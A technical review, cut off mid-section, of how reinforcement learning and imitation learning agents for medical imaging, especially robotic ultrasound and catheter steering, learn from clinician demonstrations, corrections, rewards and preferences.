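# Reinforcement learning with clinician feedback in medical imaging: demonstrations, corrections, rewards and preferences

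## How imaging agents learn from reward, and where a clinician can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Most software that reads medical images instead uses supervised learning, in which it is trained to reproduce the correct answer that someone has attached to each image. Reinforcement learning does not require someone to supply the right action at every step, but someone must still decide what earns a reward, and in medicine that takes clinical knowledge. Clinicians can contribute this knowledge by demonstrating the task, correcting the agent, assigning values to its possible mistakes, or judging its output.

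Reinforcement learning is still uncommon in medical imaging. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, counted papers year by year and found that it made up only a tiny part of the machine-learning work on medical images. A later review, *Reinforcement Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025), classifies more than 100 studies on tasks ranging from finding landmarks to planning radiotherapy doses.

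### One agent and one probe

In *Ultrasound-Guided Robotic Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hase, Azampour and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to find the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. A robot first swept an ultrasound probe along the lower backs of 34 volunteers in eleven parallel lines, 2 cm apart. The researchers divided each line into 15 segments and stored five images per segment, which gave a grid of 165 positions for each volunteer. The agent moves between these recorded positions without touching a person.

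The state is the probe's position relative to the sacrum. The agent receives only an image recorded at that position, and papers in this field often call the image the state. The actions are up, down, left, right and stop. An episode is one attempt, which begins at a random position and ends when the agent stops or has taken 50 steps. The policy is the rule that turns an image into an action, here a neural network. The researchers set the rewards by hand: 0.05 for a move towards the sacrum, −0.1 for a move away, 1 for stopping in the right place and −0.25 for stopping anywhere else.

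The agent does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards still to come in the episode:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^{k-1}\, r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. *Autonomous Navigation of an Ultrasound Probe Towards Standard Scan Planes* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used $\gamma = 0.9$ for a similar task. With this value, an agent that starts five moves from the sacrum, goes straight there and stops earns a return of about 0.80. If it first takes one step the wrong way, the return falls to about 0.59. Roughly half of that loss is the penalty, and the rest comes from reaching the final reward two steps later.

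Even with this small set of rewards, the agent learned to avoid stopping, because early in training it acts mostly at random and most of its stops are wrong. This is unsurprising, since at a discount of 0.9, moving towards the sacrum and back for a whole episode brings a total penalty of about 0.21, slightly less than the penalty for one wrong stop. On five new volunteers, the basic agent stopped at the sacrum in 18.30% of runs. Giving it a memory of earlier images and moves raised this to 36.97%. The researchers then gave the stop decision to a separate classifier trained on images with sacrum labels, which raised the figure to 82.91%. A purely supervised network that predicted the next move reached 59.64%. Reward therefore did help, but much of the final success depended on ordinary labels.

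### Learning values, or learning the policy directly

In Q-learning, the agent estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$: the return it can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. After every step it adjusts the estimate,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, made of the reward just received plus the best value available from the new position. Suppose the agent has learned that stopping at the sacrum is worth 1. A move into that position is then worth 0.05 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.95, and the move before it slightly less, so value spreads backwards from the goal. The policy follows at once: take the action with the highest value, apart from some random moves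 during training to explore. A table of values cannot cope with images, which never repeat exactly, so imaging agents use a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values from the image.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each action a probability, and the update moves its weights $\theta$ so that actions followed by a high return become more likely:

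$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

*Beyond Manual Annotation* (2025) applies this kind of update to a small network that chooses where to click on an outline, with a reward modelled on the judgement "better or worse". Returns vary a lot by chance, which makes the updates noisy. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the usual return from a state, $V(s_t)$, and replace $G_t$ with $G_t - V(s_t)$. An action gains probability only if it did better than expected. These methods also handle continuous actions, such as how hard to press. *Coaching a Robotic Sonographer* (Raina, Balakuntala and colleagues, 2024) uses an actor-critic method to control the position, angle and force of a probe on a robot arm.

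### The same scheme in other imaging tasks

Most of the work in framing a new task this way is choosing the state, action and reward. In the table, the probe guidance row follows Li and colleagues. The landmark finding row takes its state and action from the early work that Hu and colleagues describe, and its reward from *Partial Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Anatomical Landmark Localization in 3D Medical Images* (2018). The outlining row comes from *Iteratively-Refined Interactive 3D Medical Image Segmentation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2019), which treats every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as an agent, with all agents sharing one policy. The diagnosis row comes from *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023). The report writing row shows the task in its generic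 form.

| Task | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe guidance | The last four ultrasound images | One of ten small shifts or rotations | Progress towards the target position and angle; 10 on arrival |
| Landmark finding | The scan around the current point | A step to a neighbouring point | +1 if closer to the landmark, −1 if not |
| Interactive outlining | Image, current outline as probabilities, the user's clicks | Raise or lower a voxel's probability by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 | Fall in error against a stored outline |
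| Diagnosis and management | Image features and the probabilities of seven diagnoses | Name a diagnosis, or choose among dismissing, monitoring, treating locally and excising | An expert's value for that decision given the true condition |
| Report writing | The image and the text so far | The next word | A score for the finished report |

A report-writing agent may generate a few hundred words before it receives its only reward, while a landmark-finding agent receives one at every step. Frequent rewards speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns, as in the example of the shuttling probe. Potential-based shaping adds rewards without changing the best policy.

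### Why the reward is hard to specify

Clinicians care about the patient's outcome, but the training program rarely receives that information. For example, it may take years to learn whether leaving a mole alone was right, if it ever becomes clear. Every reward in the table is instead based on a substitute for the outcome, such as a probe position, an outline or a diagnosis. The reward must also reflect how much worse one mistake is than another. Barata and colleagues point out that the balance between missing a cancer and cutting out a harmless lesion depends on the type of cancer and on the preferences of physicians and patients.

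Trial and error on patients is also unsafe, because an untrained agent moves at random. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists the risks of such exploration among the main constraints on agents that act in the physical world. Developers therefore train agents on recordings, simulators or phantoms. Li and colleagues, for instance, used a simulation, where trying to tilt the probe beyond 30° led only to a penalty of 0.5.

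A simulator is also convenient because the program already has the right answer. In *USB Gym*, Intharah, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared their own ultrasound testbed with four earlier ones and found that all four compute rewards from information a physical probe lacks, such as the exact target position. An agent trained this way cannot simply keep learning from the same reward in a clinic. Success on familiar anatomy also does not carry over easily to new people. Li and colleagues' agent reached the target view in 92% of tests on people whose other scans it had trained on, but in 46% on new people. In Intharah and colleagues' simulator, the best combination of published and in-house parts started 16.0 mm from the target view on average and ended 13.7 mm away, while a controller that could read the true position ended 1.5 mm away. They had not tuned the published methods for the new setting,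 so the result is better evidence against combining parts without tuning than of a limit on what training could achieve.

When there is no target position, the reward can be based on what a good image looks like. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomical Prior-Driven Framework for Autonomous Robotic Cardiac Ultrasound Standard View Acquisition*, measured the angles, distances and relative sizes of the heart's chambers in acceptable standard views, and rewarded their agent for matching those statistics. The agent succeeded in 92.5% of simulated attempts and 86.7% of attempts on a phantom. The clinical knowledge came from professional guidelines and a collection of good images, and no clinician was present during training.

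The stored answers are also imprecise. In Li and colleagues' study, a clinician had steered the probe to each target view by hand, and a human expert's repeat attempts differed by 4.3 mm and 3.3° on average. An agent with a smaller error than this is mostly learning how one person placed the probe on one day. Tumour outlines are even less reliable. In *Rethinking Annotator Simulation*, Marinov, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked people with a medical background to mark tumours on PET scans, which show where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. A quarter of their clicks fell outside the stored outlines, partly because the edges are faint and partly because some bright regions had no outline.

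### Four channels of expert input

A sonographer could help the sacrum-finding agent by steering the probe herself while a computer records the images and her movements. Such demonstrations usually come before the agent starts practising. The recording supplies an action for each state she passed through, but skilled operators rarely get lost, so it contains little about how to recover.

The clinician could instead watch the agent practise and push the probe back when it strays. A correction comes during an attempt or just after an output, and it supplies a better action in the kind of state where the agent goes wrong, but the clinician has to be present to give it.

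Before training, the clinician sets the reward by deciding how bad it is for the agent to stop in the wrong place compared with searching slowly. This shows the agent which outcomes to aim for, but not how to reach them. Once the agent has produced results, the clinician can rate an image or say which of two they prefer. These judgements rank the outputs without showing how to improve them. An agent needs rewards far more often than any expert can give opinions, so developers often train a reward model to predict the clinician's judgements and use its predictions as the reward.

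Retzlaff and colleagues make a similar division in their survey, placing reward design in the development phase and demonstrations, advice on actions, evaluations and preferences in the learning phase. Real systems combine these channels. When an expert nudged Raina and colleagues' robot, the program used the correction both to update the policy and to reweight the terms of the reward.

Forms of feedback also differ in whether they change the network's weights. Raina and colleagues' program stored each corrected movement and trained on it, so the weights changed and the next attempt began from a different policy. In Liao and colleagues' outlining system, a click enters the network as part of the state and the network redraws the outline, but the weights stay the same, so the click doesn't help with the next patient's scan. Even during training, the click was only an input, and the reward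 came from the stored outline. Clicks can still have a large effect on the current scan. On brain tumours, five rounds of well-placed clicks raised the mean Dice score from 77.15% to 88.53%, while randomly placed clicks lowered it to 72.76%. A developer can also save the corrected outlines and retrain the network on them later, in which case the clicks do affect the weights.

Where feedback does change the weights, it can save trials or expert effort. Sample efficiency is how few trials the agent needs to reach a given performance, and feedback efficiency is how little expert time or how few expert actions it needs. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, with human experts and a bladder phantom, more frequent corrections reduced the number of steps the agent needed but increased the total number of corrections. Without corrections, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 200,000 steps,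 about eight hours of robot time. It needed about 150,000 steps with a correction every 20,000 steps, about 120,000 with one every 10,000, and about 100,000 with one every 5,000, which is roughly 7, 12 and 20 corrections. The eight extra corrections at the highest frequency saved only 20,000 steps, or some 50 minutes of robot time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each correction keeps the expert at the machine.

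### Simulated experts

In many studies, all the feedback during training comes from a simulated expert, a program that generates demonstrations, corrections or judgements from stored correct answers. Liao and colleagues explain that experiments with real physicians would take too many people, so their program compares the agent's outline with the stored one and clicks near the centres of the largest errors. *RBA* (2026), on outlining blood vessels in the eye, derives its clicks from the stored answer, "which a real user does not have". The "virtual user" in *MEOW* (2026) picks 32 random points inside an error region and clicks the one farthest from the region's edge.

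In these papers, "expert" does not always refer to a clinician. Li and colleagues started their probe agent on demonstrations from an "expert policy", a rule that uses the true position to pick the move that brings the probe closest to the target. In *MedSAM-Agent* (2026), where a language model learns to operate an outlining tool, the "expert-curated" examples come from simulated clicks on labelled images.

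A simulated expert is useful because it is cheap and repeatable, and there is little point in asking a radiologist for feedback if an algorithm cannot learn even from flawless feedback. But simulated clicks take nobody's time, so counting them gives at best a rough measure of feedback efficiency. The simulated expert also agrees with the stored label by construction, whereas a clinician may disagree with it.

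Marinov and colleagues compared real annotators with simulated ones. Eight people with a medical background, in two groups of four, corrected outlines on 16 PET scans, and four standard simulated annotators did the same task with the same software. The Dice scores of simulated and real users differed by 7.0 to 11.6 percentage points on average, and the researchers call the simulated scores overly optimistic. The difference is as large as many of the improvements reported in this field, although the study is small and covers one outlining model and one kind of scan. The researchers then built a simulated annotator that strays on about a quarter of its clicks, as the real ones had. The gap shrank to 3.6 points on the first group, which they had used for tuning, and was 3.7 points on the second, which had different people and different scans.

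## Learning from expert demonstrations

The simplest way to use an expert's scan is to copy it, which is called behaviour cloning. A network learns to predict the sonographer's next move from each recorded image. This is ordinary supervised learning with moves as the labels instead of diagnoses, so it needs no reward or trial and error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes it as the dominant way of learning from a fixed set of demonstrations.

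Given $N$ recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, training searches for the policy with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(s_i), a_i\big)$$

When the agent chooses among separate moves, such as left, right or stop, the loss $\ell$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's move. The loss is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. For continuous movements, $\ell$ can be the squared distance between the predicted and recorded movements.

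The loss covers only states that the expert reached. A low average loss therefore does not guarantee sensible actions in other states, and a policy that makes mistakes will reach such states.

### How small errors grow over a scan

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result. If a policy picks the wrong action with average probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, its expected cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

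To see where the square comes from, follow the policy up to its first mistake. Until then it stays in states the expert also visits, so the chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most about $\epsilon$. After the mistake, the probe may show tissue that appears nowhere in the recordings, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. In a 50-step scan, a mistake at step 1 costs 50 steps, a mistake at step 2 costs 49, and so on:

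$$\epsilon\,(50 + 49 + \dots + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} = 1275\,\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps where the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps each mistake can ruin. With an error rate of 1%, the sum is 12.75 steps, but the exact figure is 10.9 because a scan can have only one first mistake. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the same policy would average 0.5 mistakes per scan.

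| Error rate per step | Expected mistakes in 50 steps if each step stood alone | Expected steps lost if the first mistake ruins the rest | Upper bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32.5 | 50 (all steps) |

The bound is capped at 50 because a 50-step scan cannot lose more than 50 steps. The expected loss grows faster than the length of the scan. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the scan to 100 steps raises the expected loss from 1.3 steps to 4.9.

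Errors can also compound when recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction task in which the network receives its own previous output as input. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}\Big]$$

The formula corresponds to a case where a second mistake cancels the first. At 1% over 50 steps it still gives 9.4 mistakes.

Mistakes do less harm if only the final image matters. A policy with a 1% error rate at each step completes 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time, so it fails in at most about 40% of scans. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the policy can recover from a mistake. A probe that has slid 5 mm off course usually still shows familiar anatomy, but one that has lost contact with the skin produces a black image, which contains no information about where to move. Expert recordings contain few such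 images.

More demonstrations lower $\epsilon$ but do not remove the $T^2$ factor. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can consult the expert during training. DAgger, which has the expert label the states the learner itself reaches, reduces the growth to roughly linear in $T$ if an expert who took over after a mistake could recover within a few steps.

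### Demonstrations as a head start for reinforcement learning

An agent that learns from reward makes many mistakes during training, so it can learn what to do after one. Demonstrations can spare it the early phase of random movement. Deep Q-networks and some actor-critic methods store past steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state, in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it. A developer can load an expert's steps into this buffer before the agent takes any of its own. Hase and colleagues' sacrum-finding agent learned to avoid stopping, and a buffer loaded this way would have contained examples of correct stops from the start.

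The expert's recorded steps need rewards, and assigning them requires knowing where the target was. The recordings also contain few bad moves, which gives the agent little basis for estimating the value of actions the expert did not try, so it still has to practise by trying actions itself.

Developers can pretrain the policy by behaviour cloning and then improve it with reward. They can also keep the cloning loss during reinforcement learning to penalise departures from the expert's behaviour. Adversarial imitation instead trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward when that network classifies its behaviour as the expert's.

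*Sample-Efficient Learning with Online Expert Correction for Autonomous Catheter Steering* (2026) combines direct and adversarial imitation within an actor-critic method. The task is to steer a catheter, a thin tube that doctors push through blood vessels, from the femoral artery in the groin past several branches. The full system succeeded in 59.00% of 300 episodes. The success rate was 53.67% without direct imitation and 51.33% without adversarial imitation. Both differences from the full system are less than two standard errors, so chance could account for either.

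### Inferring a reward from what the expert did

The ultrasound simulators described earlier computed the reward from the target's true position, which is unknown in a clinic. Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid the need for this position by using demonstrations to infer a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. If that reward depends only on the image, a robot can compute it on a new patient.

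Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so every method needs an extra assumption to choose among them. The most common one, maximum entropy, treats a path $\zeta$ as exponentially more likely the more reward it collects:

$$p(\zeta \mid r) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{(s,a)\in\zeta} r(s,a)\Big)$$

A path with 2 more units of reward is then about 7.4 times as likely. Fitting this model to demonstrations gives high reward to whatever appears most often in the expert's paths. This works for a driver who goes straight to the destination, but it works poorly for sonography. A sonographer may spend a minute searching through gel, shadow and irrelevant tissue and then hold the right view for a few seconds, so the fitted model will give high reward to the search.

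### Ranking images by time

Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning rewards from exploratory demonstrations using probabilistic temporal ranking*, replaced the frequency assumption with one about order: an expert generally acts to improve the view, so later images in a scan tend to be better than earlier ones. Their method draws two images from the same recording and labels the later one as the winner. Nobody has to mark anything by hand. A network compresses each image to a short list of numbers, and a reward function turns that list into a score $r$. The model then gives the probability that image 2 came later than image 1 as

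$$P(\text{2 later than 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_2 - r_1)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded order as well as possible.

The order does not have to be right every time. An image of plain gel appears both early and late in a search, so it ranks higher in some comparisons and lower in others, and gets a middling score. A clear view of the target appears mostly near the end, so it ranks higher in nearly all of its comparisons. This only works if similar images receive similar scores. When Burke and colleagues removed the part of the training that makes the compressed version of an image retain enough information to reconstruct it, the reward simply rose with time.

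In Burke and colleagues' main experiment, a person guided a robot arm by hand through 10 searches for a blob of Blu Tack, about 30 by 20 mm, in a soft container of ultrasound gel. They call the recordings expert demonstrations but do not give the person's professional background. The recordings provided 50,000 image pairs for temporal ranking, whereas the maximum entropy method had 10 whole paths to learn from. To check the scores, they collected 5,000 human judgements about which of two images was better. The temporal ranking agreed strongly with these judgements, but the maximum entropy rewards did not.

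The robot then searched for the blob on its own, 15 times with each reward. It used no reinforcement learning at this stage. After each position, it updated a map of expected reward and moved to the place with the best combination of expected reward and uncertainty. With temporal ranking, it found the blob consistently, and its final images had an average human-derived rating of 0.254. With the maximum entropy reward, it missed more often, and the average was 0.119. The robot could not spread gel evenly as people do, so its images remained noisier than a human operator's. A blob in a box of gel is also a much easier target than a lesion in a patient, although the demonstrations involved real searching.

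### When later images are not better

The method fails if the demonstrations never reach the goal, because the last images are then ranked highest without showing anything useful. It also fails on tasks without a goal to approach. Burke and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, with demonstrations from a trained program. On a one-legged hopping robot, where steady movement is rewarded throughout, the demonstrating program scored 3,437, adversarial imitation scored 3,416, and an agent trained on the temporal ranking scored 183. On balancing a pendulum, which has a goal, temporal ranking did better than adversarial imitation.

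In some ultrasound examinations, as with the hopping robot, later images are no more valuable than earlier ones. A sweep across a whole organ is one example. If an examination collects several standard views in turn, the network would learn to prefer whichever view came last. If the recording continues while the sonographer lifts the probe, the network would learn to reward a black screen.

An agent trained on such a reward may also learn to exploit its errors. *Rank2Reward* (2024), which ranks frames of ordinary video by time in much the same way, finds that this can happen during training. This is probably because the network has only seen images from demonstrations, so its scores for other images are unreliable, and the agent learns to seek out those it scores too high. *Rank2Reward* counters this by also rewarding the agent for staying close to the demonstrated behaviour. The problem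 was less of a risk for Burke and colleagues' robot because it searched a region of only 50 by 50 by 30 mm.

### Ranking images by position

Jiang, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Robotic Sonographer*, found another weakness, which is that temporal ranking compares images only within a recording. The final frame of every recording therefore counts as the best, even if one scan ended on a better view than another. This is a particular problem for what they call "line" targets, such as a lengthwise view of a blood vessel, which a sonographer can obtain at many points along the vessel. Time order favours the point where the sonographer happened to stop.

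They ranked images by the distance of the probe from its final pose instead. The pose has six components, three for position and three for angle, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{6} k_j \left(\frac{|p_j - p_j^{\text{end}}|}{d_j^{\max}}\right)^2}$$

where $p_j$ is one component of the current pose, $p_j^{\text{end}}$ is its value at the end of that recording, $d_j^{\max}$ is the largest difference in any recording, and $k_j$ is a weight. The image with the smaller $D$ wins. Because distances are comparable between recordings, the method can pair any two images. Five demonstrations of 100 frames each give 124,750 pairs, against 24,750 if both images must come from the same scan. If a sonographer passes over the target, moves on and returns, both visits now score well.

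Jiang and colleagues first compared the methods on a 20 × 20 grid. They used five demonstrations for a single target square and ten for a line of five target squares, all from partly trained agents that took indirect routes to the target. They then trained new agents on each inferred reward and counted how often these agents stopped on the target in 400 trials.

| Source of the reward | Single target | Line target |
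|---|---|---|
| True reward | 99.3% | 100% |
| Maximum entropy | 9.3% | 3.2% |
| Temporal ranking | 47.0% | 33.2% |
| Ranking by position | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Ranking by position still depends on the final pose being good. The researchers therefore discard any recording whose final pose is far from the rest, which helps if the expert slips occasionally but not if the expert is consistently wrong.

One experienced operator supplied the demonstrations for the researchers' experiments on phantoms: a gelatin vessel, a chicken heart and a lamb kidney, the last two embedded in wax. Five recordings were enough for training. On new phantoms, the basic network scored the expert's final view at 0.01 out of 1 for the vessel and 0.21 for the kidney. The researchers then trained the network to separate features of the anatomy from features of image style, such as brightness and background texture, and to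 compute the reward from the anatomy alone. The scores rose to 1.0 for the vessel and 0.78 for the kidney.

To position the probe, the robot made one sweep over the phantom, built a three-dimensional volume from it and generated 4,643 simulated views, which took about four minutes. It then moved to the view with the highest reward and made small adjustments on the real surface. In 40 trials per phantom, the average errors were 0.9 mm and 3.0° for the vessel, 2.4 mm and 4.4° for the heart, and 1.7 mm and 4.0° for the kidney. The target pose was the average final pose from ten demonstrations by the same expert, so these errors measure how closely the robot matched one expert.

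The robot did not scan any people on its own, but Jiang and colleagues tested the reward network on recordings of the carotid artery in the neck. They trained it on six demonstrations from three volunteers and tested it on one demonstration from each of three others. The network gave the expert's final view of each new volunteer a reward of 0.99. This shows that the reward can carry over between people, but three recordings are too few to show how often it does.

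### Recent results on people and in vessels

Imitation alone, with much more training data, has worked well on living people. *UltraHiT* (2025) describes a robot that scans the internal carotid artery, whose course varies considerably from person to person. The robot learned from 164 expert scans of 28 people, or about 72,000 samples, and succeeded in 95% of attempts on new people. Li and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent succeeded in 46% of attempts on new people in simulation, but it had a different target, so the two rates can't be used to rank the methods.

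The *UltraHiT* result also suggests that errors may compound less than the compounding-error argument implies. If each sample is one step, an average scan has about 440 steps. A policy that could never recover from a mistake would have to make fewer than one mistake in 8,500 steps to get 95% of such scans right. It is more plausible that the policy makes mistakes regularly and corrects them. Real scans may help it learn to do this, because experts search and overshoot, so their recordings include some corrections.

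Huang, Cong and colleagues (2026) also trained a carotid system on data from 28 volunteers. It can explain which stage of the examination it has reached and plan the next movement. They tested it only on four recorded volumes from new volunteers. Recordings can show whether the planned path leads to the right view, but not how well the system works when the neck moves or deforms under the probe.

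Catheter navigation is further from use in patients. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) describes research done largely in simulators and flat synthetic models of vessels. *Towards Autonomous Soft Robotic Endovascular Navigation via Imitation Learning* (2025) has the largest recent demonstration set, with 647 demonstrations in 36 branching vessel layouts under simulated X-ray imaging. It used them to train a policy to steer a soft robotic guidewire to an aneurysm, a bulge in a vessel wall. The policy succeeded 83% of the time on three new layouts, and an extended version reached 75% on a layout copied from a patient's anatomy. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly with the 59% success rate of the catheter system that combined imitation with reward.

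Collecting demonstrations on this scale is easier if the expert does not need a robot. Demonstrations are normally recorded on the machine that will later do the task, as in Burke and colleagues' experiment. *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound* (2026) instead fits sensors to a handheld probe, so experts can scan as they normally do. It records the images, the contact force, the view from a small camera and the probe's movement relative to an anatomical landmark. However, a robot arm does not respond to pressure as a human wrist does, so the experts' movements may not transfer exactly. *Contact-Adaptive Robotic Ultrasound Probe Control for Tissue Exploration and Continuous Task-Relevant Visualization* (2026) uses handheld scans only to identify which axis the person corrects, in which direction and at what offset from the target, rather than to copy the movements.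 The robot's own controller sets the strength of the correction.

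## Correcting a robot while it learns to scan

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, reduces the compounding errors of behaviour cloning by training the policy on states that it reaches through its own mistakes. The algorithm, by Ross and colleagues, starts with behaviour cloning. It then runs the resulting policy, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action she would have taken. The algorithm trains a new policy on all the labels collected so far and repeats the cycle. Finally, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

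How much this helps depends on how costly a mistake is if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose one wrong action raises the expert's own remaining cost by at most $u$, and $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. With enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

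where $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and the last term does not grow with $T$. To see where the product comes from, let the learner control the first few steps of a scan and the expert the rest. Giving the learner one more step adds cost only if the two would act differently there, and then at most $u$. Over $T$ steps, this adds up to $uT\epsilon_N$.

In a 50-step scan with an error rate of 1% and $u = 3$, that product is 1.5 steps, compared with the bound of 25 for plain cloning. If even the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as 50 and the advantage disappears. A sonographer can quickly restore lost skin contact, so $u$ is probably small for most probe errors, but it is much larger for a catheter that has punctured a vessel. The comparison also somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because a 1% error rate is harder to reach on the learner's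 messier states than on those in an expert's scans. The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly with $uT$, and the expert has to label new states in each round.

In *Recon2Servo*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one round of this kind of correction for ultrasound, with a simulated expert. Their network compares the current image with a target image and estimates the movement between them. They rebuilt recorded scans into three-dimensional volumes, let the network steer a virtual probe through them, and computed the correct movement at each position from the known poses. An attempt succeeded if the probe got within 2 mm and 3° of the target in 50 steps. In volumes from five people not in the training data, the success rate rose from 71.11% to 81.81% of 720 attempts. The gain was 15 percentage points for starts 10 to 15 mm away and about 6 points for starts 2 to 4 mm away,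 which makes sense if the extra training helps with errors that build up along the way.

On a different scanner, one round raised success from 39.58% to 72.57%. That round was also the network's first training on images from that scanner, so the new images may account for much of the gain. The test used volumes from two volunteers. For scanning a real forearm, the researchers provide only video demonstrations.

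### From labelling to taking over

Labeling is harder for a sonographer than for a program, which can label thousands of states without tiring. She would have to say how she would move a probe that the robot is controlling, without seeing the effect of her movement. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this lack of feedback makes the labels worse, because people rely on feedback when they steer a machine. Some versions of DAgger carry out the expert's action part of the time, but control switches at random between the expert and the robot. This feels to the expert like a delay in the controls, and people tend to overcorrect.

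In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the expert watches the policy run, takes over when it starts to go wrong, and decides when to hand back control. The program records only the steps she controls, so the training data consist of her recoveries from the policy's mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues tested this with a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All the methods started from 10,000 expert labels and added up to 2,000 in each of five further rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner gained more control. They suspect that the human labels had become worse by then. They also warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react. In ultrasound, this is probably a bigger problem for excessive force than for a poor view, since a poor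 view harms nobody while the sonographer decides what to do.

### Corrections inside reinforcement learning

HG-DAgger trains the policy to copy the expert's recovery, even if the recovery was clumsy. A reinforcement learning agent can use the same recovery as a suggestion and rely on the reward to find out whether a different one works better.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person corrects a robot arm while it learns tasks such as inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt. The system has one replay buffer for human demonstrations and another for the robot's practice. When a person takes over, the corrected steps go into both buffers. Each training batch draws equally from the two, so training uses a given corrected step more often than one of the robot's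 own. The reward comes from a classifier that recognises a finished task.

The robots reached 100% success on all the tasks, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Imitation policies averaged 49.7%, and most were trained using HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. The researchers also trained robots on three tasks without corrections, using 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell to 48% on inserting the memory card and to zero on assembling a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan. Corrections therefore seem most useful where the robot has to keep adjusting to what it sees, as an ultrasound robot does.

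They advise the human to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Long interventions that end in success make the agent overestimate the value of the states it is in, especially early in training. This is probably because the agent credits those states with a success it could not yet achieve alone.

Corrections can also replace the task reward. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before an expert intervenes and 0 for every other step, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. The expert only needs to recognise when the task is going badly, which might suit a radiologist who can spot a bad image but is clumsy with a robot arm. On simulated benchmarks with simulated experts, RLIF did two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variant. However, if an expert misses a mistake through inattention, the agent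 receives the same reward as when the expert is satisfied.

### Coaching a robot on a bladder phantom

Raina and colleagues brought human corrections into robotic ultrasound training. An earlier conference abstract, *Learning Robotic Ultrasound Through Coaching* (2023), explains that collecting a large library of demonstrations is impractical for a procedure that involves so much physical contact. The agent therefore practises mostly on its own, and an expert occasionally corrects it.

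The agent learns by soft actor-critic, a version of the actor-critic method that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for scoring well. This keeps it exploring. The actions set the probe's position on the surface, its three angles and its downward force, which can range from 5 to 30 newtons. The state is a list of 2,048 numbers that an image-quality network extracts from the current image. The same network rates the image from 1 to 5, and the program sets the rating to 0 if the probe is pressing too lightly. With $q$ as the rating, the basic reward is

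$$r_u = \eta\,[q = 5] + \frac{q}{5}$$

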